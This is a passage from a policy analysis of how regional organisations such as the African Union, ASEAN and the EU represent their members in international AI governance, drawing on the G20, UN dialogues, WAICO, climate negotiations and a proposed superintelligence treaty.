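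But governments with the most officials to spare have an advantage in drafting the common position, and a state with unusual interests may find them left out. *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* (Sidney, 2026) shows that African governments want different things from AI policy. Egypt directs AI policy centrally, as part of its industrial planning. Morocco has aligned its data protection law closely with Europe's, partly to attract business from the EU, so a common position that demanded tight African control of data could hurt Morocco.

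Much depends on whether the shared seat is added to the members' own seats or replaces them.

| Setting | African seats | Share of all seats |
|---|---|---|
| G20 before September 2023 | South Africa | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| G20 with the AU as a member | South Africa and the AU | 2 of 21 (9.5%) |
| G20 summit in Miami, December 2026 | The AU | 1 of 21 (4.8%) |
| A body with the UN's membership | 54 states | 54 of 193 (28%) |
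| The same body, if the AU held one seat in their place | The AU | 1 of 140 (0.7%) |

In the last case, Africa would lose almost all of its voting power. A bloc vote would preserve the region's total but disadvantage a minority within it. Suppose all 55 AU members belonged to an AI initiative and split 37 to 18 in favour of a proposal. If they voted separately, they would give it a lead of 19 votes. If the AU decided its position by its two-thirds rule and then cast a bloc vote, the proposal would get all 55 votes, including those of the 18 governments that opposed it.

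### How a common African position is made

The AU's foreign ministers adopted the AI strategy in Accra in July 2024. Under the strategy, the AU Commission should lead Africa's participation in global debates on AI, including debates about "future planetary and existential risks". Before each major event, it should hold workshops where governments and outside experts agree on a common position. The strategy also calls for training diplomats and for a coordination mechanism that would include member states and subregional organisations, such as ECOWAS in West Africa.

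None of this is compulsory, so for now a government can skip the workshops and make its own deal with the United States or China. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, think the strategy could prepare the way for a binding agreement.

The Africa Declaration on AI, which ministers and officials signed in Kigali in April 2025, created another channel. According to AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the signatories endorsed an African scientific panel on AI and an Africa AI Council. The council comes under Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development. The AU Commission and the ITU jointly chair the alliance's steering committee. The signatories also promised to support national policies in line with the AU's strategy.

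Fifty-two states signed the declaration, along with the AU and Smart Africa. The AU members that didn't sign are the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic, whose territory Morocco claims. The DRC and Tanzania are two of Africa's five most populous countries, so a negotiator who presented the declaration as Africa's position would overstate its support, although the lack of a signature doesn't prove that a state objected.

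The drafting history also suggests that the largest members do not always write everything. Omilana (2025) reports in *Historic Declaration on Artificial Intelligence Launched at Global AI Summit on Africa* that Smart Africa, the company Qhala and a technology centre in Rwanda ran the process, and that the Gates Foundation supported the launch. Rwanda has about 14 million people. A small state that prepares early and hosts the meeting can do much to shape the text, and so can a foreign donor.

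The AU is preparing a more formal document, the Common African Position on AI, which covers peace, security, democracy and development. The AU Commission drafts it with help from an expert advisory group, then submits it to the AU's Peace and Security Council, a body of 15 member states. In April 2026 the Council told the Commission to speed up (*Communiqué*, 2026). By early December there was no sign that the AU had adopted the position.

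The AU may also have too many spokespeople. In February 2026 its leaders named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's champion for AI and digital health. The champion, the Commission and the AI Council could each claim to speak for Africa, and a company or foreign government could deal with whichever was most sympathetic to it.

### What the AU has done with its G20 seat

Besides the AI for Africa initiative, South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025 produced a task force on AI and data and a facility to help governments with technology policy. The African Union's leaders tried to make these results last by agreeing in February to hold an AI for Africa conference every year and to coordinate the follow-up to G20 decisions, according to the AU's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2026). They also asked the Commission for a plan covering skills, data and computing.

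Musoni and Mabika, in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, give South Africa and the AU credit for the mention of ubuntu, an African idea that people owe their humanity to one another, in the declaration that G20 leaders adopted. Its inclusion shows that African ideas can reach a final text, although it didn't commit anyone to action.

South Africa probably deserves most of the credit for these results. The Citizen's *AU chief slams US over SA ban* quotes AU Commission chair Mahmoud Ali Youssouf as saying that the AU had "relied on South Africa" to voice the continent's expectations.

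In 2026 the AU was the only African member taking part in the G20, because the United States took over the presidency and excluded South Africa. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reports that the US invitation list for the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, which is not a G20 member. The US also invited 13 guest countries, none of them African, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026). The US dropped most of South Africa's development agenda in favour of deregulation, energy and "super intelligence".

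In allAfrica's *Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's G20 Baton From South Africa?* (2026), Peter Fabricius, a consultant for the South African think tank Institute for Security Studies, concluded that African priorities had lost ground with little resistance from the AU. For example, when G20 finance ministers issued a statement, China withheld its support from four paragraphs, but the AU backed the whole text.

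This is a hard and perhaps unfair test of the AU seat, because China's objections did not bring the development items back either. The AU may also have had a reason to cooperate, because the statement included a promise to strengthen a G20 scheme for restructuring poor countries' debts. Ethiopia, which hosts the AU's headquarters, has tried to restructure its debts under that scheme. Still, the host has little reason to offer more to an organisation that accepts every paragraph.

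The AU is at least coordinating earlier. It met its member states in April to discuss their G20 priorities (African Union, *AU Member States Convene to Advance Africa’s 2026 G20 Priorities*, 2026). In October its G20 negotiator discussed a first draft of the Miami declaration in Washington. But the AU will have to speak on superintelligence without a finished Common African Position.

The seat guaranteed that someone would speak for Africa after the US excluded South Africa. It might also have made the exclusion easier, because the US could still point to an African member. There is no evidence that American officials reasoned this way, and President Trump gave other reasons, including claims about the treatment of white South Africans that Pretoria rejects. But a regional seat can become an excuse for leaving out a member state, so an AI initiative should state explicitly that a regional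 seat does not replace a national one.

### Did early coordination work in Geneva?

*Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) makes a more hopeful case for the AU. The title refers to Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires*, which identifies three centres of power over technology. American influence comes mainly from private companies, Chinese influence from state direction and industrial capacity, and European influence from regulation. The rules of all three spread abroad because other countries depend on their markets, platforms or equipment.

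Spiniello accepts much of this but objects that it treats everyone else as a recipient. The AU has an AI strategy, a convention on cybersecurity and personal data, and a data policy framework. African governments can use these texts to agree on their priorities before the final stages of international negotiations. The AU could then influence the ideas and wording of an agreement without controlling the technology, though Spiniello doesn't claim that this would make it a fourth empire.

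Submitting a common text early makes sense because by late in a negotiation the main terms are usually fixed, and a small delegation can only ask for minor changes. A good draft requires few resources and may save others the work of writing one. However, a common text does not give powerful states a reason to accept it, and the AU has less to offer or withhold than the EU does.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was an opportunity to try this approach. Days beforehand, Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) argued that African delegations should arrive with a coordinated position and insist on the AU's strategy as a reference point, because otherwise African states would go on negotiating individually with the major powers.

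Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and some of the results matched the AU's priorities. The co-chairs' summary calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, and for developing countries to be able to build and govern AI as well as use it. The AU strategy calls for the same things, but so do most developing countries, so it's hard to give the AU much of the credit.

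The AU's strategy includes human rights among its ethical principles. But *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries to which almost all African states belong, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. If African governments tried to add the strategy's language on rights to that statement, they failed.

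Uruguay's delegation delivered the coalition's statement (Group of 77, 2026). In its own statement, Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, which the coalition's statement had not done. This is a small example of how a common text can leave out a member's concern. Uruguay could make up for the omission because it also had its own seat. EU states had the same freedom. A European Commission official spoke for the EU and its members (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026), but Finland also submitted its own statement.

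African leaders were evidently dissatisfied. In September, Angola's president told the UN General Assembly that "the voice of Africans must be heard" on AI governance and other global issues, according to The Standard's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules* (2026).

The Geneva Dialogue does not refute Spiniello, though, because the Common African Position was unfinished and the co-chairs wrote a summary instead of asking governments to negotiate a text line by line. The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could be a better test if the AU adopts its position first. The clearest evidence of AU influence would be a distinctively African idea in the summary. For example, the AU could reasonably claim some influence if the summary included a category similar to the one in its strategy for risks to African values, which includes the loss of indigenous knowledge.

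### More rules, but not more influence

In *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), the Cambridge researchers Turobov, Coyle and Harding are also optimistic about regional organisations. They studied 327 documents on AI from 2015 to 2024, of which 99 came from the AU, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and 71 from the G20. A language model helped sort the documents by theme, and people checked the quotations and developed the themes. The team then mapped the connections between them.

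All four organisations prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate, but often pursued them differently. To reduce bias in AI systems, for instance, the AU wants data that represents African cultures, while APEC favours trials under a regulator's supervision. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can serve the same purpose. They conclude that countries can cooperate without adopting identical laws, and that organisations gain power by bringing rival governments together.

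The finding about shared themes is useful for anyone drafting a common text, but it provides little evidence about influence. The study examined what these organisations published, and the themes are broad enough for almost any government to support. It also presents the four organisations as a "global majority" that accounts for 62% of the world economy. That figure is for APEC, which includes the United States and China, so it can't measure independence from them. The G20's experience in 2026 supports the point about bringing governments together, but the American host held the power.

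A report by The Lawyers Hub, a policy organisation in Nairobi, and France's development agency is more pessimistic. According to iAfrica (2026), it found that African countries have become much better at regulating technology but have gained little influence over global AI rules. About 45 have data protection laws, and 39 have a working authority to enforce them, up from fewer than ten in 2015. Yet Africans are largely absent from the OECD's work on AI and had no part in writing the EU's AI Act. Complying with the Act can cost the provider of a high-risk system more than €400,000, including yearly maintenance.

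Sidney argues that rules spread when whoever writes them controls something companies need, such as a large market, government contracts or data centres. A regional seat provides none of these by itself. The AU could gain some leverage if its members agreed to buy AI systems on common terms, because a company that refused those terms would lose many customers at once. But each government would have to give up some freedom over its own contracts, which is much harder than signing a declaration.

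The Lawyers Hub report proposes a regular AI dialogue between the AU and the EU, and a fund of $200 million over five years to build Africa's capacity to govern AI. Divided equally among the AU's members, that would be:

$200 million ÷ 5 years ÷ 55 states ≈ $730,000 per state a year

This would pay for a small team of specialists in each capital. Common positions would then be better informed and harder for a few governments to dominate. The dialogue could let African officials comment on European rules before they are final. But talks between two regional bodies don't guarantee equal attention. Musoni and Mabika note that the declaration from the AU–EU summit in November 2025 did not mention the AU's main frameworks on AI and data.

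### Consensus in ASEAN

ASEAN's smaller members have better protection than the AU's because ASEAN decides by consensus. Laos, for example, can block a text that the other ten governments want. If ASEAN used the AU's two-thirds rule, eight of its eleven members could outvote the other three.

Giving every member a veto weakens the group's common position. If ten members wanted companies to test advanced models before release and one refused, they would probably agree only to encourage testing. ASEAN's members sometimes can't agree on any text. In 2012 its foreign ministers failed to issue their usual joint statement because Cambodia would not accept wording on disputes in the South China Sea. Few AI questions are as sensitive as territory, but an agreement on American chips or Chinese models could divide the same governments.

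Turobov and colleagues see an advantage in ASEAN's flexibility. It works with American, Chinese and Indian AI initiatives at the same time, so that no single power dominates. Its members can also act independently, as Singapore did by joining the Network and Vietnam by signing the agreement to set up WAICO. This independence suits Singapore, which has its own experts and receives plenty of invitations, but it is less helpful to a poorer member that was relying on ASEAN to represent it.

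Consensus also makes it easier for a state to block a proposal than to get one adopted. A small ASEAN state can keep an unwelcome commitment out of the common position, but it can't make ASEAN demand cheaper computing power if a richer neighbour objects. In the AU, a poor state has a better chance of finding a majority for such a demand, but it is also more likely to be outvoted on other issues.

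### States without a strong regional body

India and Japan have no regional body that could represent them on AI. South Asia's regional organisation, SAARC, last held a summit in 2014, largely because of hostility between India and Pakistan. Japan's region has no organisation comparable to the EU or ASEAN.

Japan and India are both already well represented internationally. Japan belongs to the G7, the OECD and the Network, and it launched the Hiroshima Process on AI. India is in the G20 and hosted the 2026 global AI summit in New Delhi. They could still object to how regional seats affect voting. India has roughly as many people as the whole AU, so if the AU cast 55 votes and India cast one, each Indian citizen would count for far less than each AU citizen. One vote per state already puts large countries at this disadvantage, but it would be more noticeable if a bloc's members consistently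 voted together.

Small countries outside a strong regional body, such as Nepal and Mongolia, have more to lose. They have few AI specialists, and an initiative that reserved its seats for major powers and regional bodies would leave them with neither their own seat nor a shared one. They can work through the Group of 77, but such a broad coalition tends to agree on general demands for access and money.

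The International Monetary Fund (IMF) offers a possible solution. Its executive board has 25 seats, and most member states share one with others, not always from the same region. Switzerland, for example, shares a seat with Poland, Serbia and several Central Asian states. An AI initiative could let countries form similar groups and rotate the spokesperson. However, an IMF director has to cast all of a group's votes the same way, so smaller members' votes can still go towards a position they dislike. Votes at the IMF also depend largely on economic size, which would be a poor way to give weaker states more say.

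### Who speaks for the citizens?

A government can gain influence through a regional body while its citizens lose track of the commitments made on their behalf. The EU handles this problem best because voters directly elect the European Parliament, which must consent to most important treaties. It consented to the Council of Europe's AI treaty, for example. Parliament has less control over informal work that needs no treaty, such as joint testing in the Network.

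The AU has a Pan-African Parliament, but national parliaments choose its members and its role is mainly advisory. A protocol that would give it more power still needs ratifications, and in February 2026 the AU's leaders again asked for a campaign to persuade governments to ratify it. ASEAN has no parliament of its own. National legislators meet in a separate regional assembly that cannot reject an ASEAN agreement.

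In both organisations, citizens therefore depend on their national governments to represent them, and some of those governments took power by force. The AU suspends members after coups. This is a reasonable penalty for the leaders, but it also excludes the country from the AU's decisions. Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Sudan were under suspension when their officials signed the Africa Declaration in 2025. An AU negotiator would claim to speak for more than 100 million people in those countries, although their governments had no vote on the AU's position.

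The AU's reliance on donors raises a related doubt. Its members pay for only 24% of its programme budget, against a target of 75%, and the EU is among the largest outside funders. It is uncomfortable for the AU to negotiate AI rules with a government or organisation that funds its programmes, though this doesn't mean that donors dictate its positions.

More openness would help and would not require a new parliament. A regional body could publish its draft position before an AI meeting, give national parliaments and civil society a few weeks to respond, and record which member states disagreed and why. Visible disagreement would sometimes weaken the negotiators' bargaining position, but a government that had lost the argument inside its region could at least show its citizens and the other parties that it had argued its case.

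## Does a regional seat make agreement easier to reach and keep?

A regional seat can make an AI agreement easier to reach if the region's governments settle their differences before the global talks begin. If they don't, the other parties have to wait or go ahead without them, as when the United States and four large developing countries went ahead without the EU at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. The EU can also make its member states keep an agreement once it is in force, but the AU and ASEAN can't.

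### Fewer parties, but a second negotiation

With 193 governments in the United Nations, the number of pairs that might have to reconcile their positions is:

193 × 192 ÷ 2 = 18,528

If the EU, the AU and ASEAN each negotiated in place of their members, there would be 104 parties and 5,356 pairs. The governments inside the three regions would still have to agree among themselves, which adds 1,837 pairs, but the total would be 61% lower than before. This is a crude measure, because most pairs of countries have little to argue about, while a dispute between the United States and China could by itself make an AI agreement fail. The reduction also disappears if the member states keep their own seats and speak for themselves, because the regional body then adds another party.

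In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described how a negotiator bargains with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the people at home who have to approve the result. He called the range of deals those people would approve a "win-set". Two sides can agree only if their win-sets overlap, so a small win-set makes failure more likely. It can also help the negotiator, who can truthfully warn that a worse deal would be rejected at home. An EU negotiator faces an extra layer, because the 27 governments that have to approve the deal also answer to their own parliaments and voters.

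Suppose countries are negotiating how many days independent evaluators get with a new AI model before its release. The United States wants a short period but would accept up to 28 days. France would accept 10 to 30 days and Germany 25 to 60. If France negotiated alone, it might settle for 10. If the EU negotiated for both countries and each had a veto, the result would have to be between 25 and 28 days, so the evaluators would get much more time. But if the American limit were 20 days, there would be no deal with the EU, even though France would have signed one on its own.

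Fritz Scharpf's *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), a study of West German federalism and the European Community, explains why a region may also struggle to change its position. The trap occurs when all the governments must agree to change a policy and the old one continues if they don't. Any government that benefits from the old policy can then block a change, or demand something in return for it, even after the policy has stopped working. Suppose EU governments unanimously backed a global limit on the computing used to train an AI model, and better methods then let developers build the same models with a tenth as much. The limit should fall, but one government with a large data centre under construction could make the EU keep defending the old one.

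The trap is therefore most dangerous for ASEAN and EU foreign policy, and weaker in the AU and most EU lawmaking, where a large majority is enough to make a decision.

### From Copenhagen to Paris

Climate talks are the best evidence on regional blocs, because the EU has negotiated beside its member states since the 1990s and African governments also coordinate as a group. At Copenhagen the EU wanted an ambitious, legally binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions. It had already committed to cutting its emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, and it offered 30% if others made similar efforts.

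*The European Union at the Copenhagen Climate Negotiations* (Groen and Niemann, 2013) found that the EU's common position hid three disagreements. Italy and Poland opposed the offer to cut emissions by 30%. Eastern European governments wanted to keep unused emission allowances, which they had because their emissions fell sharply after the end of communism. Governments also disagreed about how much to pay developing countries, so the common position promised only a "fair share".

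The EU's negotiators could not change this position without every member state's approval. It was clear before the summit that the American and Chinese targets were much less ambitious than Europe's, but the EU had no fallback plan. Its governments met at least daily during the summit but agreed on no significant change. In informal talks among about 25 parties on the last day, the leaders of France, Germany and the United Kingdom pushed aside the Swedish prime minister and the Commission president, who were supposed to represent the EU. The United States, Brazil, China, India and South Africa then concluded the Copenhagen Accord without the EU. Six weeks later, EU governments still had not agreed on a single target and reported a range of "20% to 30%" to the UN.

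Groen and Niemann put much of the blame on circumstances outside the EU's control. Even a united EU could hardly have won a binding treaty when the US Senate would not pass a climate law. But if its members had agreed on a fallback plan, the EU might have helped write the compromise.

The African Group, the caucus of African governments in these talks, did not stay united. African delegations halted negotiations to press rich countries about their targets, which showed that a bloc with little money can still stop a meeting. But Ethiopia's prime minister, Africa's chief spokesman, then announced a joint finance proposal with France that African campaigners attacked as too low. South Africa helped write the Accord, while Sudan was among the few countries that opposed it. Because of those objections, the conference could only "take note" of the Accord instead of adopting it.

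The Paris summit in 2015 went much better for both blocs. In *Explaining goal achievement in international negotiations*, Oberthür and Groen (2017) concluded that the Paris Agreement largely reflected the EU's objectives. They attributed this to changes in international politics, a European strategy that suited those changes, and favourable circumstances at the time. Their article *The European Union and the Paris Agreement* emphasises that the EU had moderated its aims and put more effort into building coalitions. EU leaders had also settled their hardest internal argument fourteen months before the summit, when they agreed to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030. The African Group won the global goal on adapting to climate change that it had proposed two years earlier, but failed to win recognition of Africa's "special circumstances" in the agreement.

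Too much else changed between the Copenhagen and Paris talks to conclude that the EU succeeded in Paris because it was more united. The United States and China had announced their targets together in November 2014. In an insider's account of the talks, Brun (2016), a Norwegian official, argues that agreement became easier because each country now set its own target. This removed a dispute that had divided Europe from the other large emitters at Copenhagen.

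The EU's success also looks larger because it had lowered its aims. Oberthür and Groen acknowledge that it accepted an agreement that was insufficient by itself. According to *More commitment, wider recognition* (2020), a policy brief from the European research project GLOBUS, the EU's acceptance of voluntary measures was vital to securing the agreement but may prevent an effective solution to climate change. The EU also did not lead alone. Parker and Karlsson (2017) surveyed participants at eight climate summits and found that those from outside the EU were less likely than Europeans to see it as a leader and ranked it alongside China and the United States.

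The evidence therefore supports only the modest claim that a bloc does better when it settles its internal disputes early and has a fallback. Even this claim may be harder to apply to AI. Governments can set their own climate targets because every tonne of emissions they avoid helps a little. But if 190 countries restrict the training of dangerous models and one does not, a single developer there could still cause the harm the others were trying to prevent.

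### Keeping a promise

A regional body that can make law is better able to hold its members to an agreement after it takes effect. The EU turned its Paris target into binding laws that give each member state a share of the work, and the Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice if it falls short. A new government in Poland or Italy can't take its country out of those laws. The United States, by contrast, left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. If the EU wrote an AI agreement into its own law, the agreement would probably also survive a change of government in any member state.

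The disadvantage of a regional seat is that commitments can be slow to update. In 2025 the EU missed a September deadline for its 2035 climate target because its governments disagreed. In November they settled on a range, from 66.25% to 72.5%. An AI agreement might need new limits every year, and a range would be useless for a rule on which training runs are illegal. Each decision also carries more risk, because a breach by the EU itself could put all 27 member countries in breach at once.

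The AU and ASEAN offer less protection, because a new government could repeal the national laws that carried out the agreement. A regional body could still embarrass a government that did this by publishing a yearly record of which countries had complied.

### How WAICO divides the regions

Some AU and ASEAN states already belong to AI bodies that other members of the same regional organisation have not joined. The table uses SESEC's list of the 37 states that had signed the WAICO agreement by early August 2026.

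| Regional body | Members that signed | Share of its members | Share of WAICO's 37 | Seats in the Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | 7 of 11 | 64% | 19% | Singapore |
| AU | 13 of 55 | 24% | 35% | Kenya |
| EU | 0 of 27 | 0% | 0% | The EU and France |

A 38th signatory had joined by November, but neither EconoTimes nor the Russian outlet Klerk.ru (2026) names it, so the ASEAN or AU figure could be one higher. The Syrian news agency SANA (2026) reported that Pakistan's foreign minister told the country's senate in October that about 50 states had joined. That is hard to reconcile with the later count of 38.

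WAICO may also now exist legally. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the effective date of both Russia's acceptance and the agreement itself. Members had already met in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

ASEAN is unlikely to reach a position on WAICO because its members are divided. Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam have signed, while the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste were not on the August list. ASEAN decides by consensus, so any of those four could block an endorsement of WAICO, and any of the seven signatories could block criticism of it. ASEAN could still agree on narrower questions, such as how to test models in Southeast Asian languages.

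The AU could adopt a position more easily, though perhaps not one its WAICO members would like. The 42 African states outside WAICO could reach the required two-thirds majority of 37 on their own. The 13 African signatories would have to persuade at least 24 other states to get the AU to support a WAICO standard.

Inside WAICO, however, the 13 African members could block a decision by voting together if consensus failed. With all 37 members voting, a decision would need 25 votes, and the other members have only 24. The 13 would not need an AU seat to do this, and the AU could be at most an observer. African governments might therefore gain more from regular meetings of the 13 than from sending someone from the AU Commission.

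Kenya's membership of both WAICO and the Network causes no conflict for now, because the two do different work. Dual membership would become awkward if WAICO promoted a testing standard that the Network's other members rejected. Meanwhile, Kenya is well placed to share each group's methods with the other.

The EU has the simplest position because none of its states has signed, so it has no internal split over WAICO to manage. However, this also means that no EU state takes part when WAICO discusses technical standards. No G7 country had joined either, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

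Pressure from China and the United States could deepen these divisions. China's foreign minister asked Indonesia in August to give WAICO strong support. *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry* (Sajid, 2026) also describes reports that Washington planned to warn signatories of its own AI statement against joining initiatives with incompatible requirements. If governments have to choose sides, a regional organisation with members on both sides will struggle to agree on a useful position.

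Relations between the United States and China may be improving, though. The two countries announced a dialogue on AI in September, and in November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

### One central body or many?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of other international bodies to weigh the case for a single international AI organisation. One organisation would have more authority than many small ones and would leave governments with fewer meetings to pay for. It could also stop them from choosing the forum with the weakest rules. But it would be slow to set up and hard to reform, and it might have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. They concluded that a well-designed central body could help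 if it dealt with a coherent set of issues, but that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than having many.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue for many overlapping organisations in AI governance. These organisations can try different approaches at the same time, and the failure of one does not stop the others. Writing for the Washington think tank Brookings, they compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one fails. The network they describe already includes the EU's AI Act, the AU's strategy and ASEAN's voluntary guidance.

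In a central organisation, a regional body could reduce the number of speakers and provide specialists for states that have none. But if its members disagreed, their deadlock could hold up the only global forum, and they would have no other to join. In a network, members can join other groups when their region cannot agree, as Singapore and Vietnam have done. The regional body could then concentrate on sharing what each member learns, but it would need enough staff to follow all those groups, which is a serious problem for the AU and ASEAN.

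The internet comparison works well for sharing test results, because a warning only has to get through by one route, but it works badly for a ban on dangerous training. A single country outside the ban is enough to defeat it, since a developer can move there. Kerry and colleagues accept that some subjects need agreement at the centre first. They think no wider consensus on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree.

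### Starting with the United States and China

The most detailed plan of this kind is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an executive council that starts with only the United States and China and could later admit other states with significant power or particular influence over AI development. The researchers want few parties to have a say over amendments so that the rules can change quickly.

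The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Europe's JUPITER supercomputer has about 1,500 times that much computing power.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Wide adherence is therefore essential, and a regional body could contribute most by helping to secure it. The EU could bring in 27 countries with one decision. Those countries might not be free to join without the EU, because the draft agreement would ban some models that the AI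 Act only regulates. The AU and ASEAN could only recommend that their members sign.

The EU could also ban the sale in its market of any model whose developer had broken the training limit, even if the developer's own country had not joined the agreement. That would put pressure on companies with European customers, but not on a government secretly training a model for its armed forces.

Europe's strongest means of influencing chip production is partly under national control. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides on its export licences. The council might therefore prefer to admit the Netherlands instead of the EU. That would be quicker, but the other 26 EU states would have no direct say over rules that bound their data centres.

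If the EU joined the council with a veto, the main danger would be delay. The EU took twenty months to ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty. It ratified the Paris Agreement in under six months, partly because its leaders did not want the agreement to take effect without them. Even six months would be far too long if a laboratory discovered that a new training method made the existing limits unsafe.

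The EU's sanctions on Russia are a better guide to how it acts in an emergency. In February 2022, its governments unanimously adopted major sanctions within days of the invasion of Ukraine. A partial ban on Russian oil then took a month, from early May to early June, mainly because Hungary objected. Both decisions required unanimity, so their speed depended on whether any government had a strong reason to hold out. The AU and ASEAN would find it even harder to respond quickly. The AU's heads of state hold one regular summit a year and ASEAN's leaders hold two, although both can call special meetings.

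One remedy is for a regional body's members to agree in advance on what their representative may accept in an emergency. Another is to let the council's decision stand unless they vote to reject it. For example, the council could lower a training limit immediately for 60 days, and a regional body could cancel the change in its own territory only if most of its members voted to do so. Under a similar EU rule, some budget fines on eurozone countries take effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects them.

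This would avoid Scharpf's trap, because a deadlock would leave the emergency limit in place instead of the old one. It would also let the United States and China shut down a European or Asian competitor for two months before anyone else had voted. Other governments would probably insist on seeing the evidence and on a rule that the council needs their consent to renew the limit.
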